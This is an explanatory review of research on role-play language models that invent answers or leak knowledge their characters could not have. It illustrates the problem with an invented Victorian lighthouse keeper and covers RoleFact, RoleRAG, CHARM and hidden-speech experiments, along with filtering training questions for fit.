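# Hallucination when role-play models are asked questions outside their character's background, and filtering training questions for fit

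## Role-play models and the questions their characters cannot answer

A role-play model is a language model that answers as a given character, who may be a figure from a novel, a historical person or someone a user invented. Developers produce this behaviour by describing the character in the model's instructions, training the model on conversations in which characters speak, or both. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys uses that include video games, emotional companions and social-science research. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites industry figures from May 2025 that give Character.AI, a service for chatting with such characters, over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters.

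Users of role-play models ask Socrates for computer code, or ask a minor character in a novel for the name of an aunt the novelist never mentioned. These are out-of-persona questions, meaning that the character could not know the answer or that the character's description gives no basis for one. Role-play models tend to answer them anyway. One remedy is a suitability filter, applied before training. A language model rates how well each training question suits the character, and the developer discards the poor matches.

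### Profiles, teachers and training

A character profile is a text describing a character's name, life, personality and manner of speech. It usually comes at the start of the prompt, so the model processes the profile, the conversation so far and the newest question as one text. Chen and colleagues divide this material into descriptions, such as background and catchphrases, and demonstrations, such as sample dialogue. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Gan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full template used for a family of game-character models from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The template has fields for identity, past experience, speaking style, personality traits, the character's relationship with the player and example dialogues. In another field, "Abilities and Knowledge Boundaries", the character's creator states what the character does and does not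 know.

A model does not always use the profile in its prompt. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a small general-purpose model received a rich profile but produced a fluent reply with little of the character in it. The paper's explanation is that, without role-play training, the profile is "merely one more block of context", and generic phrases are the safe choice.

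Supervised fine-tuning trains a role-play model further on examples, each made of a profile, a question and the reply the model should give. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each word of the reply more probable, given the profile, the question and the words before it. Formally, it lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | profile, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the words yₜ of the reply. The sum has no term for whether the character could have known what the reply contains, so training reinforces invented replies in the same way as faithful ones.

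Human writers produce good replies but are expensive, so many developers have a stronger language model, the teacher, play the character and record its replies. Chen and colleagues describe this as distilling role-playing ability from the teacher. They warn that the teacher's quality limits the quality of the data, which often need filtering.

For the Kuaishou models, Gan and colleagues wrote profiles for 25 characters, each in one version for male players and one for female players. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, played users in ten chat styles. Temporary instructions made the simulated users change the subject, ask about details in the profile or try to trick the character. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the conversations. On test characters from the same fictional world, the share of character-related checklist items that the model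 fulfilled rose from 85.1% to 90.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 77.1% to 86.8% for the 4-billion one. The checklist mixes personality, speech and behaviour with knowledge boundaries, so the gain does not show that the models gave fewer wrong answers to out-of-persona questions. The same experiments on a newer base model, Qwen3.5-9B, brought no stable improvement. The team attributes this to the base model already being consistent and the teacher data having aged.

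### A lighthouse keeper and four questions

An invented character makes the difficulty concrete. His profile has five lines:

- Post: Robert Pascoe, aged 54, keeper of the Carn Head lighthouse in Cornwall. The year is 1856.
- Life: made barrels until he joined the lighthouse service at 30; has never served at sea.
- Family: a widower with one sister, to whom he writes every Christmas.
- Temperament: patient, proud of his lamp, wary of strangers.
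- Speech: short, plain sentences.

Four questions put different demands on a model that plays him.

| Kind of question | What the user asks | A good reply | A bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | How he trims the lamp | "Cut the burnt wick off level. Leave it ragged and she smokes the glass." | "I could not tell you, sir." |
| Missing detail | What his sister is called | "Ann. She will have my letter by Christmas." | "Ann. She drowned when I was a boy, and I keep the light for her." |
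| Outside his world | For a computer program that sorts numbers | "The only programme I know is the one for the chapel concert." | "Nothing to it. In Python, write sorted(numbers)." |
| False premise | Why he left the navy | "I was never in it. I made barrels." | "A fall from the rigging off Malta. My knee never mended." |

Even the question that fits the character can't be answered from the profile alone, which contains nothing about wicks. The model has to use its general knowledge of oil lamps, because any keeper would have it, but leave aside its general knowledge of Python. An instruction to answer only from the profile would prevent the third bad reply, but it would also spoil the reply about wicks. The reply about the chapel concert is an in-character refusal, in which the character makes clear in his own voice that he does not know.

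A character's knowledge can be limited by their fictional world, the point they have reached in the story, or the languages they understand. In examples from *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (2024), Hiccup, from a story about Vikings and dragons, should not answer questions about Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, and Harry should not discuss the Patronus charm in his first year there, before he has learned of it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests cases where a character is present while others speak a language the character does not understand. If two Spanish sailors discussed a hidden cargo in front of Pascoe, he would not understand them, although the model would.

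The false premise is harder to spot because it is part of an ordinary question. *ERABAL* (2024) has a language model write such questions by picking a feature from the profile, inventing counterfactual information about it and building a query that hides the false information. For Pascoe, who "has never served at sea", the model would invent a naval career and ask why it ended.

Existing tests cover some of these cases. RAIDEN, a role-play benchmark used in *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026), separately scores script-based knowledge, script-contradictory knowledge and the role-cognition boundary. Judging by the names, these match the lamp, the navy and the computer program. No dimension's name suggests the case of the sister, which is the least clear-cut of the four.

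### Fabricated details and knowledge leaks

The fall from the rigging is a fabricated detail, meaning a specific claim that neither the profile nor the source story supports. The line of Python is a knowledge leak, because it is correct and the model learned it in training, but the keeper could not know it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this leak "Factual Overreach" in *Staying In Character*. In their example, Inspector Lestrade should not confirm a correct deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street, because Lestrade was not in the room.

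The literature calls both failures character hallucination. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for cases such as an ancient Roman who explains Python. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on replies that exceed what the character could plausibly know, regardless of what the model knows. *FURINA* (2025) defines the term much more broadly, as any deviation from the role, and separates errors about established characters, whom the model already knows about from training, from failures to keep to the supplied text about invented ones. Hallucination rates from different papers can therefore measure different things.

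The distinction affects which remedy will work. A common fix for an ordinary chatbot's factual errors is to supply it with reliable documents. Chen and colleagues point out that a character faced with a topic beyond its world should show ignorance or decline to answer, which calls for a different remedy. More text can still help against fabrication. For example, a sixth line in the profile could give the sister's name. But Pascoe's Python is already correct, so no document would make it more acceptable.

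Some replies use knowledge from outside the character's world to fabricate a detail within it. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulation of a small town whose residents are language-model characters. One of them, Yuriko, described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". The model had drawn on what it knew of the eighteenth-century economist of that name, but the neighbour had not written the book.

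### When invention is good acting

The name "Ann" is also fabricated, but most users would be glad to get it. A five-line profile leaves out most of a character's life, and a keeper who answered every question about the gaps with "I could not say" would be poor company. Actors who improvise invent such details all the time. The name is harmless because nothing depends on it or contradicts it.

An invented detail is a fault when it contradicts something already established. Pascoe's claim that his sister drowned contradicts his profile, which says he still writes to her. If he calls her Margaret twenty minutes after giving her another name, he contradicts his own earlier reply. A character taken from a book can also contradict the source story, so the freedom to invent that suits Pascoe would be risky for Lestrade. Persona consistency means how well a character's replies agree with the profile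 and with each other.

*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that interrogates a simulated person for 50 turns, with follow-up questions that build on earlier answers, and then repeats the opening questions to see whether the answers have changed. It also checks claims about the outside world by web search. Evasive answers lower the score for internal consistency, which is the harmonic mean of the share of turns with a substantive answer, C, and the share of later answers free of contradiction, N, or 2CN/(C + N). A character who gives a substantive answer one time in ten and never contradicts himself scores only 0.18.

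None of the eight groups of simulated people that Kim and colleagues tested was as consistent overall as the 63 real participants. However, their method leaves out fictional characters and does not compare replies with a profile. It would catch the change from Ann to Margaret, but it would miss the drowning unless Pascoe also mentioned his Christmas letters.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can act on the training questions, on the training replies, or at the moment of use, when the finished model answers somebody.

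When a role-play model is in use, the most direct step is to leave information the character should not have out of the model's input. Zhang tested 11 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on events that a character could not hear, understand, see or read. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact, so that Zhang could correct for lucky guesses by subtracting the rate at which replies named the twin's fact. The models used the scene's own hidden fact 60.7 percentage points more often than the twin's. When the input held only what the character could observe, this difference fell to zero, and the characters still used the information they were allowed to have. Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked hidden facts in the main tests, even when the input included them.

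Tang and colleagues apply the same idea to novels. Their system tags each fact with the characters who could know it, retrieves only the facts the current character could know, and instructs the model to admit, in the character's voice, when they are not enough to answer the question. On multiple-choice questions from eight novels, it correctly declined 81.2% of the questions the character could not answer and got 68.1% of the answerable ones right. A version without the store of facts declined 93.1% of the unanswerable questions but got only 10.8% of the answerable ones right, so a refusal rate means little by itself. Withholding facts works only on text supplied to the model, so it would not prevent the Python in Pascoe's reply, which comes from the model's own weights.

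Training can change those weights. One option is to correct the replies, so that the teacher answers the programming question with the line about the chapel concert. Another is to change the profile to fit the replies. Gan and colleagues delete from each training example every profile item that the character's replies never reflect, because they consider such items noise. They report that this improves character consistency, but the scores with and without it were 90.9 and 89.2 for the larger model and 86.8 and 86.5 for the smaller, differences well within the variation across five runs. The experiment also removed profile lines, not questions, so it applies to question filtering only by analogy.

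A suitability filter works on the questions themselves. Often an LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies text, reads the profile with each candidate question and decides which pairs to keep. It can easily keep the lamp question and drop the programming question. The question about the sister is harder because the profile mentions her but doesn't name her, and the navy question looks suitable to any judge that overlooks four words in the profile's second line. If the account of fine-tuning above is right, dropping a question also has a drawback. Removing the programming question keeps the Python reply out of the training data, but it also prevents the teacher from writing the reply about the chapel concert.

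## Why characters invent answers: the RoleFact interviews

Whether dropping training questions can help depends on why role-play models invent answers. Researchers usually point to a combination of causes: a character's profile specifies few facts, a language model continues text in the most likely way, training favours answering over declining, and the model can fill gaps from its vast general knowledge. All four apply to the question about Robert Pascoe's sister.

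### How the keeper's sister gets a name

Pascoe's profile mentions a sister he writes to but not her name, so a direct answer to a question about her name has to add a fact. Some systems widen such gaps by cutting every character's persona text to a fixed length, regardless of its original length. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) attributes hallucinations partly to this practice.

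The model then computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next word given all the words so far, draws one word, and repeats. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) point out in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that after a description of a character, the most plausible continuation is a reply that such a person would give. A man who writes to his sister knows her name, so in a novel his next line would contain it, and "I don't know" would be strange. A name is therefore a more probable continuation, and Ann was a common one in Victorian England.

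The model comes up with a name only once the question arrives. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers that agree with its earlier ones, without having fixed on an object. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. Regenerating Pascoe's reply might likewise produce the name Mary. Whatever the model writes becomes part of the conversation, and later replies build on it. Shanahan and colleagues add that novels and screenplays supply a model with stock plots, which may be why an invented sister drowns. Their argument is conceptual and mainly concerns models trained only on next-word prediction.

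Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason why such models make up specific facts, even when their training text contains no errors. Call the set of valid statements V and the set of plausible but false ones E. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a statement from E. Now use the same model as a classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_c is the share it misclassifies, then

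err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their actual frequency. Ordinary next-word training keeps δ small. A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model cannot distinguish right dates from wrong ones, err_c approaches one half and the error rate approaches 1.

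A related theorem covers facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how many more don't appear in it at all. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The name of an aunt whom a novelist names once is a fact of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover the name of Pascoe's sister, because no answer is right or wrong, but the model is in a similar position because it has learned what an answer looks like and has no particular one to give.

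Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a model has probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. Of the ten popular benchmarks the team reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

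In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same four researchers later tested a simple remedy on 4,326 factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who chose models by accuracy alone would have rejected the change. The remedy would work badly for Pascoe for a different reason. His two answers might well be Ann and Mary, and he would then say he didn't know his own sister's name. Both papers study ordinary factual questions, so the claim that accuracy scoring makes role-play models less willing to decline is an inference. Fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it may also make it more likely to invent answers.

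The model draws the content of an invented answer from its general knowledge. Shao and colleagues blame character hallucination on this knowledge, which is far broader than any one person's. A model playing Pascoe can draw on Victorian names, shipwreck stories and Python. A model playing a film character can also draw on the rest of the film's plot and the plots of thousands of other films.

### Interviews with film characters

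*Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, by Nafis Sadeq and colleagues, was the first large test of these failures. The team collected film and play scripts for 1,152 stories and had GPT-3.5 divide them into 2.4 million events, each with a position in time. They then assembled 72,000 interview questions for more than 2,000 characters. The scripts let them check whether replies were accurate, which earlier studies had judged by raters' impressions.

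A quarter of the questions, 18,000, are adversarial. GPT-4 wrote them to connect a character with something from another story, for example by asking Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock of *Star Trek* influenced him. Another 18,000 are open-ended, such as what Hagrid's fondest memory of Harry Potter and his friends is. They test whether a remedy has made characters too cautious. The remaining 36,000 place the character at a particular moment in the script, when it should know only what has happened so far, and ask for the next line of dialogue or a comment on the scene.

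Sadeq and colleagues call a reply a "cross-universe hallucination" when it accepts material from another story. Given an ordinary role-play prompt, a model playing Anakin fabricated a detail by calling Spock "a wise mentor and a trusted ally". A temporal hallucination brings in events from later in the character's own story. A model playing Harry Potter on his first evening at school was asked about a strange look from his teacher Snape, and explained it by Snape's guilt and a prophecy that Harry would not hear about for years. This is a knowledge leak because the facts are correct but Harry could not know them yet.

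To score a reply, a language model splits it into single claims, such as "Anakin was a friend of Spock", replacing pronouns with names. Factual precision is the share of these claims that the story supports. A character could score well by saying almost nothing, so the team also counts supported claims per reply to measure informativeness. For temporal hallucination, the researchers checked unsupported claims from 500 samples by hand and counted those that came too early in the story. The name Ann and the drowning would lower factual precision equally, since the story supports neither.

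### How RoleFact decides what to keep

RoleFact, the remedy in the same paper, lets a model use its general knowledge only where it is fairly sure of it. No further training is involved. The procedure has five steps:

1. The system retrieves scenes relevant to the question, and the model drafts a reply from them and the profile.
2. The model splits the draft into claims.
3. It compares each claim with the retrieved scenes and keeps those they support.
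4. For every other claim, it answers m times from memory whether the story supports it. If k of the answers are yes, the claim stays when k/m is at least the threshold t.
5. It rewrites the draft without the rejected claims, and may correct a false premise in the question.

A lower threshold admits more general knowledge, so replies are fuller but reveal more of the future. The team tried different values on a separate set of questions and chose t = 0.6, so three yes answers in five checks would be enough.

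The table compares RoleFact with three simpler methods on the adversarial questions, all using GPT-3.5.

| Method | Factual precision | Supported claims per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and retrieved dialogue | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| Same, keeping only claims found in the retrieved text | 0.65 | 2.8 |
| Same, with the model reviewing its own reply | 0.63 | 3.1 |
| RoleFact | 0.72 | 3.7 |

The 18% improvement that the paper reports is relative. The share of supported claims rose from 0.61 to 0.72, so more than a quarter of the claims still had no support. Temporal hallucinations fell by 44% in comments on scenes, from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies, and by 33% in continued dialogue, from 57.2 to 38.5. The two smaller models also improved, though Vicuna-7B's temporal hallucinations on scenes fell only from 39.2 to 33.4. All three models are now long out of date, so these numbers describe the problem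 as it stood in 2024.

RoleFact made replies only slightly less informative. With GPT-3.5, the number of supported claims per reply fell by at most 0.2 on any of the four tasks. The strict method, which kept only what the retrieved text contained, reduced that number by a full claim on adversarial questions. It also made characters sound less like themselves. Human raters gave its speaking style 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary method and 5.3 for RoleFact.

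Some of the gain in precision comes from the design, because RoleFact deletes claims that fail a check much like the one used for scoring. The improvement still seems real, since human ratings of factuality rose from 4.9 to 6.1. But checking claims against a story is of little use for an invented character like Pascoe. No script mentions his sister, so applying the check strictly would delete her name along with the drowning.

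### Does general knowledge help or hurt?

Sadeq and colleagues attribute hallucination to the influence of the model's general knowledge, but one of their experiments shows that much of what the characters got right evidently came from that knowledge too. They made the prompts anonymous so that the model could draw less on what it had learned about the character in training. Precision fell from 0.72 to 0.56, when it should have risen if general knowledge only caused errors. The drop was larger than when they removed the retrieved scenes (0.58) or the profile (0.64).

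In the stories of *How to Train Your Dragon*, precision declined from the best-known characters to the most obscure. The team attributes this to the model having learned too little about minor characters. When the team left out the ten most popular characters in each story, RoleFact's relative gain was 23%, somewhat higher than its average. These results also fit the theory about facts that appear only once in the training text, but the team did not count how often each character appeared there.

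General knowledge therefore affects the two kinds of character hallucination differently. A knowledge leak can occur only if the model has information about the later plot. Fabrication is more likely when the model has little information about the character and must answer from general knowledge of people and stories. Withholding knowledge should reduce leaks but could increase fabrication.

### RoleRAG and questions beyond a character's knowledge

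*RoleRAG* (Wang, Leung and Shen, 2025) begins with a small failure analysis in which GPT-4o-mini played seven characters from the Harry Potter books. Each character answered ten general questions about interests and attitudes and ten specific ones about experiences and relationships. Human raters found the specific answers worse, particularly for characters who appear less often. A later comparison of six models scored hallucination from 1 (none) to 10 (worst). Scores ranged from 1.3 to 1.6 on general questions and from 2.6 to 3.1 on specific ones. This difference is consistent with models making up answers when a question requires details they lack.

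The evidence that rarer characters hallucinate more is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Harry Potter, who appears most, had the lowest hallucination score at 1.69. But Hermione Granger, the second most frequent, scored 2.58, worse than Roger Davies, the rarest of the seven, at 2.08. The pattern is clearer in a separate score for accurate, character-specific detail, where each of the three most frequent characters did better than any of the other four. Neither pattern is firm, because each character was asked only twenty questions.

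Wang and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. First, a character may have several names, as when Anakin Skywalker becomes Darth Vader, so a search under one name misses facts filed under the other. Second, models answer from their own knowledge even when the character could not know the answer.

Their remedy addresses both. A language model reads novels and encyclopaedia articles, lists the people, places and things in them, merges different names for the same thing, and records how they are related. When a question arrives, the language model identifies the things it involves and labels each as known or unknown to the character, with a reason. If something is unknown, the system gives the role-play model that label and the reason. If a specific thing is known, the system retrieves a description of it and its relationship to the character. For a general topic such as hobbies, it retrieves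 relevant items directly connected to the character.

Much like a suitability filter, the labelling step checks whether a question fits a character. But RoleRAG does this when the model is in use, and a poor fit leads to an in-character refusal instead of a deleted training example. A model playing Pascoe would get a warning if asked about Python. If it were asked about his sister, the system would search for a name that no document contains.

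The largest gains came on a set of 357 questions for five Chinese characters, 117 of them outside the character's knowledge. With GPT-4o-mini, the hallucination score fell from 4.20 to 2.70, and the share of replies that kept within the character's knowledge rose from 71% to 86%. When the team tested the method's two parts separately on this set, merging names alone raised that share from 74.5% to 77.0% and the new retrieval step alone raised it to 76.2%, while the two together raised it to 85.7%. The labelling may need good information about a character to work well.

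Smaller models gained less from RoleRAG. On the Harry Potter questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters hallucinated slightly more with RoleRAG (2.35) than with a bare instruction to play the character (2.20), and much more when an ordinary profile was added to the instruction (3.66). Wang and colleagues observed that smaller models made less use of the retrieved text, and that models often contradicted it. Gaps in the profile therefore cannot fully explain invented answers, because a model may invent one even when given the right information. GPT-4o produced the scores, and people corrected them on two of the three question sets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's ratings were generous and may have influenced those people.

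### What the experiments test

Of the possible causes, these studies test general knowledge most directly, because Sadeq's team reduced its influence and measured the result. RoleRAG indirectly supports the idea that missing details matter. Larger models generally hallucinated less when they received relevant facts, but the facts came with warnings about unknown topics.

There is also some evidence that role-play models simply continue the scene, although it comes from knowledge leaks. Zhang reasoned that if a model writes as an all-seeing storyteller, it should leak hidden facts about as often when playing the character as when writing the line as the scene's author. The open-weight models fit this prediction. When the character could not understand the speech containing the hidden fact, the models used that fact 82 percentage points more often than guessing would explain when playing the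 character, and 76 points more often when writing as the author. When the speech was out of earshot, the figures were 87 and 81. But those facts were in the prompt, so the experiment does not show how a model arrives at a name like Ann.

None of these experiments tests whether training that favours answering makes characters invent answers. Without retrieval, Doubao Pro, a commercial model trained for role-play, kept within the character's knowledge in 86% of replies to the Chinese questions, more than any of the other five models. This suggests that training can help, but Doubao differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the reason. More capable models do not necessarily hallucinate less. *FURINA* found that reasoning before answering improved role-play but increased hallucination. Models also often identify what a character could not know and answer anyway.

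A suitability filter changes which questions a model is trained on. The role of training is the part of this account with the least direct evidence, and neither RoleFact nor RoleRAG changed the training questions.

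## Recognising a limit and answering anyway: two experiments of 2026

If a model playing Robert Pascoe, a lighthouse keeper in 1856, writes Python, it may have missed that Pascoe could not program a computer. Or it may answer correctly when asked whether Pascoe knows Python, but still write the code on request. The difference matters to developers because better information about the character helps only in the first case.

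Studies of how models reason about other people's beliefs had already found a similar gap. *SimpleToM* (2024) uses short everyday stories in which somebody lacks a piece of information, and compares questions about what that person knows with questions about what they will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß gave these questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026). The model got 99.4% of the questions about mental states right but only 28.9% of those about behaviour, although each question had just two possible answers.

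Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 tested whether role-play models recognise a limit and answer anyway. In September, Han and colleagues published CHARM, which tests facts stored in the model's weights, such as knowledge of Python. Zhang's study followed in October and tests facts in the model's input, such as what the Spanish sailors say in front of Pascoe. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (2024) also separates requests that conflict with the context from requests that conflict with stored knowledge.

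### Shakespeare and the chess prodigy

Han and colleagues chose 40 characters, eight from each of five regions: the English-speaking countries (Britain and the United States), Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are real and half are fictional. The questions are answered by the 20 characters who count as historical.

Some questions are about modern concepts such as the smartphone. Han and colleagues call this limit temporal, whereas *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* uses that word for a character's own future. Cross-universe questions are about people from outside the character's world. For example, William Shakespeare is asked about Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*.

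The model first answers a yes-or-no question in character, such as whether Shakespeare knows Beth Harmon. The right answer is always no. In a separate conversation, still as Shakespeare, it answers a multiple-choice question about who taught Harmon to play chess. Of the five options, one is true (Mr Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage), three are false, and the last is "I cannot answer that question", which is the right choice for Shakespeare. The full set has 680 yes-or-no questions and 1,332 multiple-choice ones.

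The Compliance Gap is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers even though it said the character did not know the topic. Recognition Failure is the share that it answers after saying the character did know the topic. The two rates add up to the share of questions on which the model fails to abstain.

| Model | Compliance Gap (%) | Recognition Failure (%) | Abstained (%) | Correct "no" (%) |
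|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 91.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 10.5 | 37.5 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.3 | 4.5 | 45.2 | 86.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 87.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 33.6 | 2.0 | 64.4 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 15.8 | 59.5 | 62.6 |

All six models had a larger Compliance Gap than Recognition Failure rate. The gap accounted for more than 90% of the improper answers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, but only a little over 60% of those from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, two smaller models that often failed to recognise the limit.

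The overall rates combine two kinds of question with very different results. GPT-5.5's gap was 4.5% on modern concepts and 87.8% on people from other worlds, and Gemini-3.5-Flash's was 6.8% and 55.6%. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people and things are harder to suppress than general modern concepts.

The wording of the questions may also contribute. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is about Shakespeare's own life, so no substantive option can be true of him, whereas the chess question has a true answer whoever is speaking. Under the prompt, the model must both "select the correct answer" and choose what the character would most likely say, and these instructions conflict for the chess question.

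Characters from Spain had the largest average gap, at 56.0%, and Korean characters the smallest, at 36.5%. Han and colleagues think that having more knowledge may make it harder for a model to withhold an answer. The pattern is inconsistent, however. GPT-5.5 had a larger gap for Korean characters (50.4%) than for English-speaking ones (38.9%).

### Did the model know the answer?

A model that picks the true option may simply have been lucky. For the cross-universe questions, Han and colleagues therefore ask the model for the same fact again while it plays the person concerned. As Beth Harmon, it has to say who taught her chess. They count a case as a parametric override, meaning that knowledge in the weights has overridden the role, if the model

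- said that Shakespeare did not know Harmon,
- picked the true option as Shakespeare anyway, and
- picked the true option again as Harmon.

The override rate is the number of cases that meet all three conditions divided by the number that meet the first two:

override rate = N(said no, true as Shakespeare, true as Harmon) / N(said no, true as Shakespeare)

The figure is 510/519 (98.3%) for GPT-5.5 and 388/388 for Gemini-3.5-Flash. For Qwen3-8B it is only 51/101, so about half of its apparent leaks may have been guesses. As a further check, Han and colleagues asked the questions without a role, and GPT-5.5 got 95.6% right.

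Verified overrides are knowledge leaks rather than fabricated details, because the fact is true but the character shouldn't know it. The override rate excludes every case in which the model picked a false option. GPT-4o's rate of 78.3% is based on just 60 cases. It answered about 571 cross-universe questions after recognising the limit, and roughly nine in ten of those answers were false. GPT-5.5 gave about 643 such answers, of which 519 were true. Knowledge leaks are therefore the main failure of the newer models in this test, but not of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's false answers aren't quite inventions either, since it chose them from the options provided.

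### How firm is the recognition?

Since the right answer to every yes-or-no question is no, a model that always answers no would score perfectly on recognition, and all its later errors would count towards the Compliance Gap. At least one label is also doubtful, because the historical characters include the film boxer Rocky Balboa, who appears in films set in the 2010s and could well have seen a smartphone.

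The questions are also asked in separate conversations, so a correct "no" in one does not show that the model took the limit into account in the other. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o the yes-or-no question first in the same conversation, its abstention on cross-universe questions rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. They caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with the "no" it had just written. Having the relevant limit in the preceding text also helped in Saxena and colleagues' stories, where a reminder of the person's mental state raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%.

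Models may be worse at recognising a limit when they take on a role. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 dead historical figures and asked them who was president of the United States at various times. They also trained a simple classifier to detect from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity whether the figure was dead or alive. The classifier was almost always right when the prompt asked for information about the figure, but only about 85% of the time when the prompt told the model to be that figure. Models may therefore give some improper answers because they represent the limit poorly while in character, even if they can state it elsewhere.

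Bai and colleagues also used open questions and found that some replies both refused and answered. Only 18.7% of Llama's replies to questions about presidents after the character's death were refusals, and 60% of those refusals also contained an answer. In one, Marie Curie says she does not know the 46th president, then adds, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden." CHARM's multiple-choice format would force such a reply into one category or the other. It also has no option for a good in-character refusal, such as Shakespeare asking who this Mistress Harmon might be.

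### What the sailors said

Zhang lets models respond freely. In the main tests, a character from a role-playing game is present while someone speaks Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which the character does not know, or speaks English out of earshot. The model's input contains the spoken words and a structured description of the scene, which lists the character's languages or marks the speech as inaudible. A companion then asks the character about the speech.

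Each scene has two versions, to correct for lucky guesses. In Pascoe's scene, the sailors could say in version A that there is brandy in the boathouse, and in version B that there is tobacco in the chapel. Everything else stays the same. Net use is the share of replies that name the object or place from their own version, minus the share that name one from the other version.

Suppose a model ignores the sailors' words but likes stories about smugglers' boathouses. It names A's fact with probability a and B's with probability b, whichever version it has read. Version A then gives a − b, version B gives b − a, and the average is zero. If the model uses the sailors' words in a share s of its replies and guesses in the rest, the average is

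s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s.

Subtracting the twin's rate therefore removes guessing from the average, but it can't identify which individual replies were guesses. As a further control, Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, and only 0.3% of replies then named the hidden fact.

Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72 points for inaudible speech. Every model was above 45 points in both conditions. Gemma-4-31B, playing a character who was out of earshot, reported "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". When the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, net use was still 53 points.

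Zhang tested whether each model recognised the limit by showing it the same scene and asking, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For unknown languages, ten of the 11 models were right in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes the models judged correctly, net use was 68 points, no lower than in the whole set. In one reply, the character denied understanding the speech and then gave its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

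The results for inaudible speech are less clear, because two models, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, misread the scene in about half or more of the cases. But Zhang's evidence that models recognise the limit is stronger than CHARM's. In a later set of scenes, four of the models also answered questions about events the character could perceive, so always saying no would have scored 50%. Three of the four were right at least 91% of the time in every condition.

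The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When these four models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points. For example, a model playing Pascoe might leave the sailors' secret out of his speech but still send him to the boathouse.

### Models that keep the limit, and when they stop

Most of the proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in all four main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. These models repeated speech that the character could follow in about 99% of control scenes, so silence does not explain their low scores. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points when the scene listed the character's languages, but fell to 3 when Zhang allowed it more reasoning.

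These results are consistent with GPT-5.5's poor score on CHARM. The models are different, and Zhang's scenes state what the character can access, whereas in CHARM the model has to work out that Shakespeare could not know of Beth Harmon.

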